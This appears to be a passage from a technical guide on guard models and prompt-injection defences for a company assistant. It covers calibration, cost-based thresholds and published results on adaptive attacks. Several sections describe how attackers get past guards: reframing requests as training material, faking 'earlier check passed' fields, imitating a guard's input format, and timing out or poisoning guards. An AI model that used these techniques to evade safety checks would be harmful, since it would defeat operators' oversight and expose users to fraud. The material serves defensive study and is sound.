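A threshold can also fail because the traffic changes. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections of attacks and harmless requests. They used another 149 prompts to choose each detector's threshold and a further 149 to test it on the kinds of prompts it was trained on.

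They then ran three tests on unfamiliar material, each half attacks and half harmless prompts. The first mixed 384 harmful requests with 384 ordinary instructions. The second had 678 prompts, and the harmless ones included words typical of attacks by design. The third was a standard prompt injection benchmark of 3,986 prompts. They repeated everything with three random divisions of the original pool and averaged the results.

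The detectors ranged in complexity from one that weighted words and word pairs by how distinctive they were to fine-tuned encoders, including DeBERTa. Macro-F1 in the table is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, at the threshold chosen in advance. The other columns show the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate.

| Test | Word weights: macro-F1 | Word weights: caught at 1% | DeBERTa: macro-F1 | DeBERTa: caught at 1% | DeBERTa: caught at 10% |
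|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar material | 0.60 | 28% | 0.93 | 74% | 97% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.50 | 11% | 0.75 | 34% | 59% |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | 0.81 | 23% | 0.73 | 35% | 64% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 0.67 | 4% | 0.64 | 10% | 45% |

On the lookalike test, the word weights had the higher macro-F1, but DeBERTa caught more attacks at a 1% false positive rate. A company's choice between them would depend on how many false alarms it could accept. If DeBERTa caught only 10% of the attacks in the company's traffic, as it did on the standard benchmark, it would flag 10 attacks and raise 999 false alarms each day, a precision of 1%.

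LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner used without retraining, performed just as unevenly. It caught no attacks on the lookalike test at a 1% false positive rate. On the standard benchmark, at a 5% false positive rate, it caught 33%, more than any of the researchers' own detectors.

These catch rates should not be taken as typical of commercial products, because the training set was tiny and DeBERTa's results on the lookalikes varied widely between the three divisions. The drop in catch rates from familiar to unfamiliar material is the more useful finding, and a good reason for the company to test on its own traffic.

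Poor calibration is unlikely to be the main cause of detectors' weakness at strict thresholds, though Akinrele and Gowda suggest, without having measured it, that it explains much of the problem. The share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate depends only on how the detector ranks the prompts, and the usual recalibration methods change the scores without changing their order. If a detector ranks harmless prompts above attacks, the company needs to train it on better data or replace it.

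### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often it turns out to be right. For example, about 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The operator needs good calibration to set a threshold in advance and know what effect it will have.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computes it by grouping a model's verdicts by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a guard gives 600 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 85% of them right, and gives 400 with 70% confidence and gets 65% right. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 percentage points.

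In tests of nine guard models, six of them on prompts, most were overconfident. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%. On a set of jailbreaks, it had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a model can classify attacks well and still give misleading probabilities. These models date from 2024 or earlier. The guard without reasoning in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* had a calibration error of only 4.3%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.5%.

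Temperature scaling divides the raw score *z* by a constant *T* before converting it to a probability, so that *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)). The builder chooses *T* to fit a labelled sample. For example, when *z* = 4, setting *T* = 2 reduces the probability from 0.98 to 0.88.

Good calibration on a test set does not carry over to traffic with a different share of attacks. Scores can be corrected for this using odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. In a test set that is half hostile, the odds that a random request is hostile are 1 to 1, but in the company's traffic they are 1 to 999. The company therefore has to divide the odds for each score by 999. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the test, which become 9 to 999 in the company's traffic, a probability of about 0.9%. This assumes that the attacks and the harmless requests are otherwise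 like those in the test.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) measures what happens when operators trust the scores. The models tested include Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities for questions the operator defines and writes no text. Jev's calibration error ranged from 0.034 on one set of prompts to 0.29 on a document-filtering task.

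The researchers set a limit on the share of passed items that turn out to be harmful, then compared three ways of choosing a threshold. When they used the limit itself as the threshold, which is safe if the scores are perfectly calibrated, the harmful share exceeded the limit in 42% of the cases they could measure, once by 73 percentage points. When they chose a threshold that met the limit in a labelled sample, the share exceeded it in 52%, but usually by much less.

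The third way adds a margin for chance. For each candidate threshold, the builder counts the harmful items among those that would pass in a labelled sample. They then calculate how likely a count that low would be if the true share of harmful items equalled the budget, and accept the threshold only if that probability is at most 10%. This method exceeded the budget in 7.8% of cases, but in 129 of 282 settings no threshold met the test.

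It also needs a lot of labels. Even if no harmful item passes in the sample, a budget of *α* requires at least ln(0.1)/ln(1 − *α*) passed items. A 5% budget requires only 45, but it is meaningless for the company, because only 0.1% of passed requests would be hostile even if everything passed. A budget of 1 in 10,000, roughly what the classifier with a 90% catch rate achieves, would require 23,025 passed requests, none of them hostile. The guarantee also assumes that future traffic resembles the sample, and attackers can change the traffic.

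### Choosing thresholds by cost

Once the company has a usable probability *p* that a request is hostile, it can choose the response with the lowest expected cost. Let *L* be the loss when a hostile request passes, *B* the cost of blocking a legitimate request, and *R* the cost of a review. Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Passing the request costs *pL* on average, blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, and reviewing it costs *R*.

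Passing has a lower expected loss than review when *pL* < *R*, which means *p* < *R*/*L*. Blocking has a lower expected loss than review when (1 − *p*)*B* < *R*, which means *p* > 1 − *R*/*B*. Review has the lowest expected loss between those two values.

With invented costs of *L* = 1,000, *B* = 20 and *R* = 5, the company should pass requests below 0.005, block those above 0.75 and review the rest. Even a request that is 99% likely to be innocent goes to review, because passing it would cost 10 on average and a review costs 5. Without reviewers, the company would have to block everything above *B*/(*B* + *L*), about 0.02. If the score were calibrated to a test set in which half the requests are hostile, the review band would run from 0.83 to 0.9997.

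The idea comes from Chow's 1970 rule. In the simple form given by *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), every error costs 1 and referring a case costs *c*, so the system should refer cases with probabilities between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice, but the 2020 paper points out that the system only has to place each case on the correct side of a threshold. The company should therefore focus its labelling on requests that score near its thresholds.

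The classifier flags 1,089 requests each day. Passing them all would cost 90,000, blocking them all would cost 19,980, and reviewing them all without error would cost 5,445, if the company has the staff to do it.

The loss also depends on what the request would do. For a small refund with *L* = 30, review would start at 0.17. For a change of bank details with *L* = 10,000, it would start at 0.0005, which is half the average rate of hostile requests. The company would then review every such change unless the classifier put the probability that it was hostile below 0.0005.

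### When reviewers miss attacks

If reviewers approve every legitimate request but catch only a share *h* of hostile ones, review costs *R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*. It is cheaper than passing when *p* > *R*/(*hL*), and cheaper than blocking when *p* < (*B* − *R*)/(*B* + (1 − *h*)*L*).

| Share of attacks that reviewers catch | Review starts at | Blocking starts at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.75 |
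| 90% | 0.0056 | 0.125 |
| 50% | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 20% | No review | 0.020 |

A small drop in reviewers' accuracy greatly lowers the blocking threshold. If reviewers miss one attack in ten, the company should start blocking at 0.125 instead of 0.75, because each missed attack costs 50 times as much as a wrong block.

When reviewers catch only 20% of attacks (*h* = 0.2), review is never the cheapest option. It is cheaper than passing only above 0.025, but blocking is already cheaper than review above 0.018. With these costs, review is worth having only if reviewers catch more than about a quarter of attacks. Sending the day's 1,089 flags to reviewers who catch 20% would bring the total cost to 77,445, nearly four times the cost of blocking them all.

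### Adding the option to ask

A question costs less than a review, but a hostile user can lie in reply. If asking costs *Q*, honest users always answer satisfactorily, and a share *d* of hostile users reveal themselves or give up, the expected cost of asking is *Q* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. With *Q* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, asking has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 0.0025 and 0.0056, and perfect review has the lowest above that range.

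That band is narrow because this calculation counts only the benefit of questions against hostile requests. Questions are mainly useful for ambiguous requests, which need a separate estimate. If the system has a probability *q* of misreading the request, and a misreading costs *M*, it should ask when the question would resolve the ambiguity and *qM* > *Q*. If two customers are called Henderson, for example, *q* may be 0.5 even though *p* is close to zero. The company therefore should not treat asking as just a milder response to hostility than review.

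### A published set of thresholds

TypeSafe AI publishes a recipe for using Jev as a guard. Jev estimates separate probabilities that a message is a jailbreak, asks for harmful help, asks for personal medical advice or suggests self-harm, and it rates severity from 0 to 3. If any of these probabilities reaches 0.35, the system sends the message to review. At 0.70, it blocks jailbreaks and harmful requests, and sends messages about self-harm to a support service. If a message due for review has a severity of 2 or more, the system blocks it instead.

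Under the cost rule, a review band from 0.35 to 0.70 makes sense only if a wrong block is slightly worse than a harmful pass. At the company's costs, a harmful pass is 50 times worse than a wrong block, so the thresholds look far too high. But if Jev's scores were calibrated to a test set in which half the inputs were hostile, a score of 0.35 would correspond to a probability of only about 0.05% in the company's traffic, and the thresholds would be too low. The company can't tell which is the case without labelled examples from its own traffic.

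In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the recipe on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones chosen to resemble them. They gave the same questions and thresholds to two GPT models from OpenAI and three versions of the Chinese model GLM. "Flagged" means any response other than a pass.

| Model | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Median delay |
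|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 23.9 s |

Jev was the fastest model and had the most false alarms. As with Uber's test, the 27% is not a forecast for ordinary traffic. The thresholds may also be poorly suited to Jev. On a different set of prompts, Messoudi and Mansar used labelled data to choose the threshold, which cut the share of harmless prompts that Jev turned away from 31% to 3%. But the share of passed prompts that were harmful rose from 3.3% to 12.8%, still within their limit of 15%.

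Thresholds transfer even less well between models. When Li and colleagues used Meta's Prompt Guard 2 to look for injections in tool results, it gave injected texts a median score of 0.002, and a threshold of 0.5 would have caught none of them. They then used clean examples to reset the threshold, aiming for 1% false positives. With the new threshold, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 64% of the injections but flagged about 5% of the clean texts, because many clean texts had identical scores.

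The same request can also get different responses on different tries. When the researchers repeated identical inputs, the response changed 1% of the time with Jev and 5% to 9% of the time with the other five models. A request near a threshold may therefore get through if the user sends it again.

Attackers can also change the score itself. In the most effective attack on this recipe, the researchers added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might attempt the harmful act, for a training slide. GPT-6 Astra then passed 56% of the requests it had previously flagged, compared with 9% for Jev. Some of those passes may be reasonable, since a general explanation can be harmless. The seven requests that Jev passed all had a confidence below 0.7 on the severity rating, so a rule that sends low-confidence verdicts to review would have caught them.

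Jev did worse on phishing emails, which no single cue identifies. It caught 62% of them, while the GLM models caught 77% to 81%. When fake data fields stated that earlier checks had cleared the email, Jev missed 29% of the phishing emails it had previously caught. When a single sentence described the email as a training example, Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of those it had previously caught. The company assistant also reads email, so its builders should never let a sender's text fill a field that the classifier treats as the result of an earlier check.

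## Defending against prompts written to get past the checks

An attacker who gets a refusal can reword the prompt and try again. Developers often rely on tests with a fixed list of known attacks to show that a defence works, but these tests don't measure how well it withstands such repeated attempts. Most defences do far worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested.

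### Early filters for garbled text

Some early jailbreaks used a program to search for a string of characters that made a refusal unlikely when added to a harmful request. The strings were unreadable and unlike anything a user would send, as Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji note in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026). Several early defences took advantage of this.

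A perplexity filter measures how badly a language model predicts a text and blocks the text if its score, the perplexity, is above a threshold. If the model gives the text's *n* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is the *n*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ). For example, a sentence in which every token had a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, while gibberish might reach several thousand.

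Paraphrasing has another model rewrite the request before the main model reads it, which should destroy the string but keep the meaning. A third method makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, has the main model answer them all and follows the majority. If each altered copy independently had a 30% chance of producing a harmful answer, the majority of 11 answers would be harmful only about 8% of the time, but the company would pay for all 11.

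These methods do little against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, which have normal perplexity and keep their meaning after a paraphrase or a few typing errors. Bayoumi and colleagues found that, on 300 harmful tasks, paraphrasing cut the success rate of a fixed set of prompts from 34% to 31% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 22% to 14% on Llama 3.1 8B, both small models.

### Marking text and repeating the task

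Other defences change the prompt to help the main model distinguish the user's task from text it should only read. Marking, also called spotlighting, puts untrusted text between special markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. Repeating the task, also called prompt sandwiching, states the user's request again after the untrusted text so the model doesn't lose track of it. When an employee asks the company assistant to summarise an email, the application could mark the email and then repeat the request for a summary. A safety reminder also adds an instruction to the prompt, but it tells the model to decline harmful requests.

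These methods need few resources and no training, but they only work if the model obeys the operator's text over the attacker's, which the attacker is trying to prevent.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested these defences against a jailbreaking model that had up to ten attempts at each task and could read each reply before writing its next prompt. The researchers also built a layered defence, which marks the user's message, adds a reminder and then has the model review its answer separately before releasing it. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B.

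| Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 74% |
| Safety reminder | 23% | 60% |
| Marking | 20% | 57% |
| Layered defence | 10% | 45% |

Most of the increase came from the extra attempts, since first attempts succeeded about as often as the fixed prompts. An attacker that never saw the replies still beat the layered defence on 41 of 100 sampled tasks. Hiding the reason for a refusal therefore gives little protection, and limiting the number of attempts probably gives more. The layered defence also raised refusals of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, from 10% to 20% on Qwen and from 8% to 26% on Llama.

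An earlier version of the layered defence protected only the prompts that a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful tasks, and those tasks accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

### Trained detectors and adversarial training

Trained injection detectors are usually small encoders. Akinrele and Gowda's tests showed that they can miss most attacks of a kind missing from their training examples.

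In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on jailbreaks from five attack methods. WildGuard caught almost all the prompts with optimised strings, but only 55% of those from a method that uses a model to repeatedly revise a request in ordinary language. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of the prompts with optimised strings and 30% of the revised requests. The researchers' own detector, which caught 100% and 78% respectively, uses the probabilities the main model gives to possible first words of its answer. It blocks requests whose pattern of probabilities is close to that of known harmful ones.

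The detectors may have been right to pass some of the prompts counted as misses, because Bayoumi and colleagues found that an attacking model tends to soften its request into a harmless one unless told not to. But the attacks targeted the main models rather than the detectors, so an attacker who tuned prompts to a detector would probably get more of them past it.

Adversarial training is meant to help a guard model catch attacks it previously missed. Developers find these attacks, add them to the model's training examples with the correct labels and retrain it. They can also train the main model to ignore injected instructions. How well this works depends on how well the examples cover later attacks.

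### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published tests of 12 defences against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack:

- Gradient-based attacks use a model's internal calculations to find changes that make a prompt more effective.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for prompts that work.
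- Search has a language model keep rewriting the most promising attempts.
- Human red-teaming took the form of an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat each defence and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They tested eight of the defences against injection on agents doing office and travel tasks. The table gives the results for seven of them, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main model. It leaves out the eighth, MetaSecAlign, which is itself a main model. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the search could make up to 800 attempts at each scenario.

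| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median attempts when search succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Marking | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the task | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard detector | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
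| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small encoders, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. Many of the injections that got past them looked like routine office notices and contained nothing obviously harmful. A stricter detector would catch more of these but would also flag more ordinary text, and these detectors already flagged a lot of it. With Protect AI or PIGuard, the agent completed about half as many legitimate tasks as it did without them. A company would probably have to loosen either detector before using it, which would let more attacks through.

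MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's task. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from an injection, and MELON flags it. On another main model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with that information.

The five defences missing from the table also failed. RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt, let through 98% of jailbreaks, and Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to break off harmful answers, let through all of them. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in data, but attacks succeeded 100% of the time against StruQ and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel has a detector model repeat a secret key and flags any input that prevents this. The attack got past it every time and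 made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Most of the 12 defences had originally reported success rates near zero for attacks.

People did better than the automated search. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best person who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most individual submissions failed, and some defences made success much rarer. In one scenario, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning from 11.1% to 0.4%, but so many people tried that somebody still got through.

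Most companies rarely face attackers this well equipped. The search also received each detector's score and verdict after every attempt. An attacker could get the same feedback from a freely available detector by running it on their own computer, but getting it from a private detector would be harder.

The main model also matters. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and 47% with marking. This drop seems to be an exception to Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompt-based defences added no robustness, although separate runs of the search can vary a lot.

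### Defences tested since then

Some developers now report that their defences survive adaptive attacks. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports that an automated search for attacks on its guard found none that worked. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard for web agents that learns from attacks aimed at it, and reports near-perfect recall on such attacks. Such results depend on how hard the testers tried. For example, the adaptive test in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) used standard injection patterns and synonym swaps, which are much weaker than the attacks of Nasr and colleagues. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive tests of web-agent defences, including WARD's, as limited in scope.

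More persistent attacks have again broken most of the defences they were tried on. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence configurations, revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only defence that held used ordinary application code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works when the operator knows exactly what must not get out, such as a password.

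*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, so that an attacker has to evade all of them at once. That should make attacks harder, but Nasr and colleagues also got past combinations of detectors.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that known injections, collected in a public red-teaming contest, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes as they search for injections. It reliably tricked even models that had looked robust on public tests, and all the models tested became less resistant as the attacker grew more capable.

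In these scenarios, the attacker tried to trigger an irrelevant tool call, such as logging someone's vital signs when the user had asked to book a tutor. Models may resist harmful calls better than irrelevant ones, but an attacker might be able to combine several harmless-looking calls into something damaging. The researchers switched off Google's separate injection filters, so the results apply only to the models themselves.

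### Attacks that make a guard judge the wrong text

A guard model has to read the text it judges, so attackers can target the guard itself. Many guards receive their instructions and the untrusted content together in one block of plain text. Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, studied content that imitates the guard's format, so that the guard judges a harmless passage supplied by the attacker and clears the harmful request that comes with it.

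Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard, flagged 75 requests, but one such attack got all of them past it. For each of the five guards in the main benchmark, at least one kind of attack got through with 93% or more of the requests the guard normally flagged, although simpler evasion partly explains some guards' failures. Telling Shieldstral to ignore instructions inside the content didn't help, because the attack doesn't need to contain instructions.

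Kanwat retrained Shieldstral on examples of these attacks. The training target for content *c* with parts *s*₁, *s*₂, … was max(*f*(*c*), *f*(*s*₁), *f*(*s*₂), …), where *f*(*x*) is the original guard's score for text *x*, so a harmless passage can't bring the target below the score of a harmful one beside it. A version trained with only the original request's score as the target flagged just 0.8% of texts that combined a harmless request with a harmful added passage, while the main version flagged all of them.

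The table compares how well the retrained guard and a simpler filter handle kinds of attack that were not in the guard's training. The filter flags any text containing patterns from a fixed list.

| Defence | Attacks cleared | Harmless structured texts flagged | Harmless texts with a harmless imitation flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 75.0% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Pattern filter plus original guard | 23.2% | 58.6% | 87.5% |
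| Retrained guard | 0.8% to 1.6% | 5.0% | 0.7% |

The filter by itself flagged 54.8% of the harmless structured texts, which included forms, chat logs and FAQs. The company assistant reads forms and invoices all day, so this filter would be unusable there. Retraining led Shieldstral to flag almost no additional harmless texts. On Llama Guard 3, retraining cut successful attacks from 82.0% to 2.5%, but the share of harmless texts flagged because they contained a harmless imitation rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

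The retrained Shieldstral still failed against an adaptive attack. A search that could read the guard's score up to 300 times per item got 47 of 50 harmful items past the guard, mostly with an arrangement that the training examples rarely covered. Putting the content between reserved markers that an attacker can't reproduce reduced this to 34. For 26 of the 47 items, adding harmless text that imitated nothing also got the item past the guard, so about half of the remaining weakness doesn't depend on imitation.

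Even with no attack, both the original guard and the retrained one missed more than half of the harmful texts in the test, so a company that fixes this one flaw may still have a poor guard. The company should also avoid showing the guard's scores to users or senders, because the search relied on those scores.

### Attacks that make a guard block harmless users

An attacker can also exploit a guard's false positives. Zhang and Xiong (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used full access to Llama Guard 3 to find short, harmless-looking text that makes it reject almost anything. Inserting about 30 characters of such text into an application's prompt template blocked over 97% of users' requests.

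Images can have the same effect. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made small changes to ordinary photographs so that guards would flag them as unsafe. An attacker could post such pictures online and wait for people to use them in legitimate requests. When the attacker had full access to the guard, the attack worked 76% to 86% of the time across four guards, even though the attacker did not know what users would ask. Against one guard, compressing the image as a JPEG reduced the success rate only from 78% to 71%. But a picture made for one guard worked on another less than 4% of the time, so a company with a private guard faces less risk than one that uses a well-known open model.

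Shi and colleagues report false positive rates of at most 0.4% for the unaltered pictures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) attributes this to the test's design, because Shi and colleagues used only pictures that the guard had passed and replaced any prompt that caused a false alarm. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about false positives in ordinary traffic. The same paper found that one guard blocked 76% to 81% of harmless text chosen to be difficult.

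Other attacks stall the guard, for example by making it reason until it runs out of time. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), malicious content got through when the application allowed content after a time-out. When the application instead blocked after 30 seconds, it stopped 34 of a web agent's 55 actions, and the agent completed 3 of 10 tasks instead of 5.

If the guard times out, the company assistant's response could depend on the requested action. It could still answer a question about opening hours, but it should hold a refund or a change of bank details until the guard works again. An attacker could then use a time-out to delay refunds, but not to get one approved.

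### Generating new attacks to retrain the guard

Attackers keep finding new methods, so some developers generate attacks automatically and retrain the guard on them. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects jailbreak strategies from public sources, varies them and keeps those that work on a test model. With 200 strategies and at most 60 attempts per request, it got past Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard on over 99% of the requests in one benchmark, taking about three or four attempts on average.

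The researchers then trained a new guard from Qwen3Guard in rounds, each using attacks generated against the guard's current version. The new guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine test sets, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard. A guard trained on a fixed collection of attacks from the strongest version of the attacker caught 89.6%, so generating new attacks as the guard improves seems to help.

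They also disguised harmless prompts in the same ways as harmful ones, so that the guard would not learn to flag the disguise itself. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the finished guard let through 80%. A guard trained without the disguised harmless examples let through 59%, and one trained without any harmless examples let through only 25%. If the company retrains its own guard, it should likewise include harmless examples, such as genuine invoices and policy notices that look like injections.

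The guard can still fail to stop kinds of attack it wasn't trained on. When Qi and colleagues left whole families of attack out of the training, those attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early version of the guard and 26% of the time against the final one.

HASTE, a system from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, works in a similar way on the Protect AI detector. In *Proactive Hardening of LLM Defenses with HASTE*, Chen, Aranda and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite known attacks, then used the ones the detector missed to generate more. The most effective version cut the detector's accuracy from 95.9% to 37.0% in one round and to 31.8% after ten. But some of the prompts may not have been real attacks, because a judging model gave 65% of those generated in the first round the lowest possible score for harm, and the researchers filtered them only lightly.

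Retraining raised the detector's accuracy on a separate set of prompts from 82.1% to between 93% and 94%. Training on paraphrases of known attacks raised it to about the same level, so the benefit of seeking out missed attacks is unclear. Chen and colleagues drew the separate set from the original collection, so the results measure how well the detector handles familiar attacks. An attacker who writes new prompts to beat the retrained detector could succeed much more often.

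### What a breakable filter is worth

A filter can still be worth using because most attackers won't make hundreds of attempts to get past it. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and in their tests PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero. It also raised the median number of attempts in a successful search from 13 to 46, which gives an operator more chances to notice the attack. Heavier investment can make attacks harder still. Bounty hunters testing Anthropic's production cascade found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

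Extra attempts only matter if the operator acts on them, for example by suspending an account after three flags in a day. An honest user who sends 20 requests in a day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, would have about a 0.1% chance of suspension if the errors were independent. The real chance would be higher, because people often reword a refused request and trigger the same error. Suspending accounts also doesn't stop an injection hidden in a supplier's email. Its author can test versions on a copy of an open detector and send only one that gets through.

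Suppose that 95 of the company's 100 daily hostile requests come from casual attackers and five from determined ones, and that the filter stops 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. It then stops 86 requests a day, which is worthwhile if the worst result of a miss is an embarrassing answer. But an average of 4.5 determined attempts get through each day. If each one leads to a fraudulent change of bank details and a loss of 10,000, the figure used earlier, the company loses about 45,000 a day. The real loss would probably be higher, because successful attackers would come back.

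No realistic improvement in the filter makes that acceptable, so the company needs a defence that doesn't depend on recognising the attack. For example, ordinary software could refuse to change bank details until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file. The assistant could also plan its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, so that an email can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because injections were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. But they note that these designs suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a document before it knows what to do.

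Defences that control an agent's actions also need adaptive testing. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warned in June 2026 that nobody yet knew whether they would survive a strong adaptive attack. It proposes that testers assume the attacker knows the rules, and that they include attempts to trick the person who approves an action.

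## Asking for missing details before the system acts

Better filters won't help when an honest user leaves out a detail, because the user isn't trying to get past them. If a customer with three recent orders types "refund my order", the assistant has to find out which one they mean or guess.

### What a request can leave out

A request can lack a detail that the tool needs, such as the amount in "Give the customer a partial refund." It can also be ambiguous, as "close the Henderson account" is when several accounts match that name. Or it can contradict itself, for example when a customer wants to cancel an order, get all the money back and still receive the parcel on Friday. The assistant might guess the refund amount or pick the most likely Henderson account, but no guess can satisfy the contradictory request, because only the customer can decide which part to drop.

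*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaps in a request by the kind of information affected. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the records and inputs to use, and the constraints are the limits on what the system may do. Each can be ambiguous, with several reasonable readings, or missing. Missing constraints are the hardest to notice, because a request looks complete without them.

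### The clarification loop

An application can handle all these gaps with the same loop:

1. Detect the gap. The application compares the request with what the tool requires, here an order number and an amount, and looks up whatever it can. If only one of the three orders has arrived, a complaint about a broken parcel already identifies it.
2. Decide whether to ask. The application compares the expected cost of guessing with the cost of a question.
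3. Choose the question. A good one separates the remaining possibilities and asks for something the user knows.
4. Use the answer. The application puts the answer into the tool call and checks it against the customer's own records. It should accept an answer only from the user, and never from an email that happens to contain an order number. The answer identifies the order but doesn't show that the parcel really broke, and questions about a user's purpose need separate treatment.
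5. Stop. The application proceeds once another question would cost more than it saves, though it may still need the user's approval for the finished action. If two or three questions haven't settled a risky request, it should pass the request to a person.

The application should finish this loop for the whole request before it takes any step it can't undo. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to cancel a flight and book another. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which would leave the traveller without a flight.

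### A refund with three candidate orders

Suppose the customer's message and history give a 70% chance that the customer means the first order, 20% the second and 10% the third. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, as *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The three orders contribute 0.360, 0.464 and 0.332, so the total is about 1.16 bits. The entropy would be zero if the assistant knew which order the customer meant, and 1.58 bits if all three were equally likely.

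The information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces entropy. Suppose the assistant asks, "Is it the first order?" The customer says yes 70% of the time, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise, the second and third orders remain, with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. The expected remaining entropy is 0.3 × 0.92, or 0.28 bits, so the question gains 0.88 bits. Listing the three orders and asking which one the customer means gains the full 1.16 bits and takes hardly any longer.

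The earlier cost rule, *qM* > *Q*, determines whether the assistant should ask at all. If it picks the first order without asking, its chance of being wrong, *q*, is 0.3. With a question still costing 0.5, it should ask when 0.3*M* > 0.5, or when a wrong refund costs more than about 1.67.

A question with higher information gain isn't always more useful. Asking "Is it the second order?" gains 0.72 bits, compared with 0.88 for asking about the first. But either question cuts the chance of a wrong refund from 30% to 10% if the assistant then picks the most likely remaining order. A company that can estimate its costs should use them to choose the question.

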